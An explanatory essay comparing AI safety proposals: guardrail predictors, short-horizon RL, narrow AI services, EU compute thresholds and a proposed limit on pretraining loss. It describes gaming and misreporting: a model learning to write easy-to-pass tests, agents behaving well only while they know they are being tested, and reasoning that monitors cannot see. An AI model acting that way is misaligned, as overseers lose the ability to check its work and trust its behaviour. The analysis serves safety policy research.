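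Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the chance of serious harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high. Suppose an agent is about to release a chemical. One theory, which has a 90% probability, implies that the chemical is harmless, and another, which has a 10% probability, implies a 50% chance of harm. The overall chance of harm is 5%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% blocks the release. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would have allowed it.

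This proposal removes the system's goals but keeps its broad knowledge. A guardrail that checks any action an agent might take would need knowledge of medicine, software and human behaviour, so its knowledge might have to be as broad as the agent's.

The main objection is that people can easily turn a general predictor into an agent. A short program could ask it which action would most probably achieve a goal, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would have strong reasons to do this, because agents are more useful and can learn faster by choosing what to investigate. The Scientist AI proposal might prevent a system from developing unintended goals, but it would not stop a person from giving it one. Developers would still have to control who could use the predictor and what software those users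 connected to it.

Predictions can also influence what they predict. If a system forecasts a run on a bank and the forecast becomes public, customers may withdraw their money because of it. Training that rewards accuracy could then favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed an objective without this incentive in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). A random device hides some of the answers from everyone, and only the hidden answers count towards the reward. Nobody has read them, so they cannot have affected the outcome. But the system learns to predict what will happen if nobody sees its answer, which may not be what the questioner wants to know.

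An AI trained not to have goals could also be less capable, since RL probably accounts for much of o3's lead over GPT-4o. Developers of Scientist AI could still reward accurate predictions, but they would have to show that this improves capability as much as rewarding solved problems and completed tasks.

### Short horizons

An agent trained by RL usually maximises a sum in which later rewards count for less:

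return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts for 37% as much as an immediate one. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, so training gives the agent no reason to accept a lower reward now to gain resources or mislead a supervisor for a later benefit.

*MONA* (2025), by Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tests a version of this idea. The method rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be in the long run, but never for what happens later. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary RL taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA prevented this because success at the second step no longer added to the reward for the first.

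The overseer supplies the foresight, so the agent learns only strategies that the overseer recognises as good. This would be a serious limitation in a game like chess. AlphaZero was rewarded only for the final result, so it could discover moves that human experts did not appreciate. The limitation may be acceptable in office work, where a manager would want to understand a plan before approving it anyway.

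In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (Science, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues proposed a legal ban on developers building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They argued that safety tests are unreliable for such agents because an agent might recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

A training objective with a short horizon can still produce a broadly capable model. An agent that is good only at reaching goals on the next step need not contain a world model, but language models acquired broad abilities even though their loss scores one token at a time. They can also write long plans, because their training text includes long plans that people wrote. Shortening the horizon removes a reason for training to favour long-term scheming, but the model can still learn what it needs to know to make a long-term plan.

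### Separate services in place of one agent

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future with many AI services and no single general agent. Each service has a limited task, budget and deadline. One might design a bridge, another look for faults in the design, and a third estimate its cost. Together the services could eventually do almost anything, because some would develop new ones. Drexler's proposal goes furthest of all these towards avoiding breadth, because each service could stay narrow.

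Much of the case for Drexler's proposal for AI services comes from ordinary engineering. Developers can test a component more thoroughly when it has one job, and they can use independent services to check each other. Having money or influence next year would do little to help a service that has an hour to check a bridge. Drexler also separates training a service from using it, so a service could improve greatly between versions without having self-improvement as a goal.

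Developers have mostly built general models instead. These lead in programming and mathematics, so companies tend to offer one broad model for many jobs. Drexler took account of this in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), which gives general models separate roles. Some propose plans, others criticise them, and people choose between the results. This version still divides the work but no longer avoids broad models.

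The economic objection is that customers will pay for a system that can finish a whole job without supervision. If a project has 300 steps and a person needs two minutes to approve each one, the approvals alone take ten hours. A competitor that lets a single agent complete the project will often be cheaper. Even if every developer sold only separate services, a customer could write a program to connect them.

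Competition does not always favor autonomy, though. Banks require a second signature on large transfers, and airlines pay for two pilots, because mistakes are expensive. Drexler's approach is most likely to survive where the law or an insurer makes someone pay for mistakes. Elsewhere, it would need a rule that also binds competitors.

### How European law identifies a general model

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. It defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition includes training on a large amount of data with "self-supervision at scale" only as an example, so a model trained on a different objective can also qualify. Under one of the Act's explanatory recitals, models with at least a billion weights that are trained on a large amount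 of data using self-supervision at scale should count as significantly general.

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines with a more practical test. A model is presumptively general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so we can apply the test to some models described earlier:

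| Model | Objective | Approximate training compute | Output | Meets the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Next token | 3.2 × 10²³ | Language | Yes |
| LLaDA | Masked diffusion | 1.1 × 10²³ | Language | Yes |
| Evo2, largest version | Mainly next DNA letter | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | DNA | No |

The training objective alone would be a poor legal proxy for the breadth of a model's abilities. Evo2 learns by self-supervision at scale and took about seven times as much computing power as GPT-3, yet it cannot draft a letter. LLaDA has a different objective from GPT-3 but a similar range of abilities. The kind of data is a better guide, since only varied text has produced broad transfer in the experiments compared earlier. The Commission's emphasis on language fits that evidence.

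A model that outputs language can still fall outside the definition if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines give the example of a model that transcribes speech. Models for playing chess, forecasting weather or sharpening images are also outside. The Commission treats the test as an indication, so what a model can do still determines whether it meets the definition. That is sensible, because a future agent might develop broad abilities through reward in a rich simulated world and produce actions instead of words.

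Evo2's exclusion is reasonable under a rule about general models, but dangerous narrow models then need separate rules.

Computing power has become a weaker proxy too. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* reports that pretraining used 90–99% of total training compute when the EU drafted the Act. Developers now get much of a model's ability from synthetic data, imitating stronger models, and training in reasoning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a disclosure by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many far less.

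That figure is the threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so those laws could miss some of the most capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵, the level at which the EU already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A lower threshold would catch more models, but better algorithms will keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability.

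### A limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 would limit a result of training instead of the resources it uses. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss). They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and would then agree on the next limit.

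One possible milestone is a method to replace today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects this monitoring to become less reliable as loss falls, and expects models to notice more often that they are being tested. Loss has some advantages as a basis for the limit. It reflects many abilities at once, saturates more slowly than a benchmark, and can be measured before RL begins. It might also give warning of abilities that nobody has designed a test for.

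The limit would keep the breadth that models already have, and stop pretraining from adding more. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges:

- Different laboratories' losses are hard to compare.
- A loss does not correspond to a particular danger.
- Models can improve by means other than pretraining.
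- Nobody knows how low the loss can go.

Comparing loss between companies' models is probably the easiest of these problems to solve. Anthropic's tokenizer divides text into more pieces than OpenAI's, so its models' loss per token looks lower, and a common limit per token would treat them as closer to the limit. Davidmanheim objects that a fair proposal shouldn't leave competitors to explain why it needs adjusting. Several OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not proposed a specific rule and that the correction was easy. Larsen and colleagues agree that an independent organisation could prepare a shared set of test data without much trouble.

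### Would the limit stop the most capable models?

Kaplan, writing for Anthropic, regards loss as an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, partly because it does not measure what RL adds. A loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale, for example, would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is much more capable.

The objection is correct about reasoning models, but Anthropic's own figures for 2026 are more favourable to Pachocki. 机器之心 reports these losses and scores, which include three models that Anthropic had not released:

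| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss and the capability score rank the models in the same order in 20 of the 21 pairs. The exception is Opus 5.5, which beats the August model despite a slightly higher loss. A limit on loss would therefore have worked reasonably well for these models. But all of them come from one company that was improving both pretraining and RL during the same months. If a limit stopped pretraining from improving, the company would have more reason to concentrate on RL, and loss could stop being a reliable guide to which models are more capable.

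METR also found that the scores of OpenAI's models on the Epoch index did not accelerate in 2026 as much as the fall in their loss did. A fixed reduction in loss therefore does not correspond to a fixed gain in ability, so regulators could not expect evenly spaced limits on loss to correspond to equal steps in capability.

### Can developers make the loss look worse?

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could raise the measured loss without making the finished product much worse. According to 机器之心, possible methods include changing how the step size shrinks at the end of pretraining, adding other terms to the loss, training by text diffusion, or letting the format of the test data differ from that of the training data. Customers don't choose a product by its pretraining loss, so a worse loss would hardly hurt the developer. To get a low score on a capability index, however, a developer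 would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

A model can have a high loss and still be very capable. Suppose a model assigns half its probability at every step to a meaningless token that never occurs. Every correct token then has half its former probability, so the loss rises by log 2, or 0.69. A model with a loss of 0.70 would now have a loss of 1.39 and appear much worse than GPT-3.5, but anyone could restore its full ability by deleting the extra token. In an even simpler example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains one.

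An auditor would notice tricks this crude. Larsen and colleagues suggest that technical auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to recover abilities the developer may have hidden. But they admit that it may be unclear what counts as cheating. For example, a company might have good reasons to switch to masked prediction. The model's loss would then be hard to compare with a next-token model's, as is already true of diffusion models.

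Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to the same post, thinks a developer could easily raise the loss while barely harming the abilities that matter. Which of them is right depends largely on how closely auditors could inspect the training run. If auditors had full access to it, manipulation would be risky for the developer. If companies reported their own figures, a limit on loss would depend on their good faith.

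### Would it push developers towards riskier training?

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to train smaller base models much harder with RL. They might also add next-token prediction to the RL stage, where the limit would not apply. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to seek a high score by unintended means. 机器之心 reports that flawed environments contributed to some recent alignment incidents.

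Kaplan supports the argument with automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour:

| Model, from weakest base to strongest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan's explanation is that a stronger base model generalises better from alignment training. But Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was the most aware of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also involved different base models that went through post-training together, while the objection concerns a weak base model with much more RL. To test that objection, researchers would need to train both kinds of model to the same level of ability and compare their behaviour.

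Better pretraining can also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this and notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. But he replies that better pretraining also produces better monitors. Better monitors help when the evidence is in the model's actions, but they cannot read reasoning that the model never writes down. Neither company has shown which danger is greater, so the third objection is a stronger reason to limit RL too than to leave pretraining unlimited.

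### The advances that developers would save up

Larsen and colleagues of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, analyse a simple version of the limit, in which developers train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They conclude that it would help, but less than other ways of slowing development. They worry mainly that researchers would keep discovering better algorithms without using them in large training runs. Someone could steal these discoveries, or a company could use them all at once when the limit ended.

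OpenAI's internal model of November 2026 had a loss of 0.732. If a limit held the loss there for six months while research continued to make reductions possible at the rate METR measured, 0.156 a year, the next model could have a loss of about 0.65. It would skip the range of 0.68–0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities, so researchers would have no intermediate model to study. This estimate probably exaggerates the jump, because some of the recent progress came from more computing power and from lessons learned in large training runs, which the limit would prevent.

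Larsen and colleagues reply that a delay can be worthwhile even if faster progress follows it, as long as the benefit of the extra time outweighs the harm from the later speedup. Developers could also lift the limit gradually. Other ways to slow down have similar side effects. A company that moves its computers to safety work can move them back, and one that delays a release still has the stronger model. Stein-Perlman would prefer to limit the computing power available for AI research, and doubts that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe.

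Larsen and colleagues partly agree with Kaplan about RL. They think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways to build stronger systems despite the limit. They treat this as a reason to add further limits, including one on research into pretraining algorithms. Pachocki's wording allows for such limits because it refers to "other measurements" besides perplexity.

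### What a limit has to measure

If RL can raise a model's ability while its pretraining loss stays the same, a limit has to include a measurement of the finished model. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds a measure of how a company divides its computing power. These last measures would detect progress from AI doing more of the research, whatever the next model's training objective.

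A capability index has its own weaknesses. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. This matters little for a single limit, which only has to separate models above the line from those below. A series of limits is harder to plan, because ten points may mean a small improvement at one level and a dangerous one at another. An average score can also hide a sharp rise in one ability, so developers would still need separate tests for abilities such as attacking computer systems.

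Patel, a machine-learning researcher, is looking for a measure between loss and benchmarks. Patel starts from expert solutions to a task and looks for a signal that changes as smoothly as loss. Such a signal could give earlier warning of a specific danger, provided experts can write good solutions without creating a manual for misuse.

A company can use a model for its own research long before releasing it, so a test at release may come months too late. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies and test unreleased models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested waiting some days after finishing a new model before using it for AI research.

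Even a thorough test measures only what a model can do after the training it has had so far. Suppose developers agree on a limit of 190 and a finished model scores 175. If another round of RL added the 22 points that separate o3 from GPT-4o, the model would reach 197 without any further pretraining. The developer would have to retest the model at its highest reasoning effort after every substantial round of training, and leave a margin for what the next round might add. If the weights are public or stolen, other people can train the model further without having to retest it, so the margin must cover every objective they might use.
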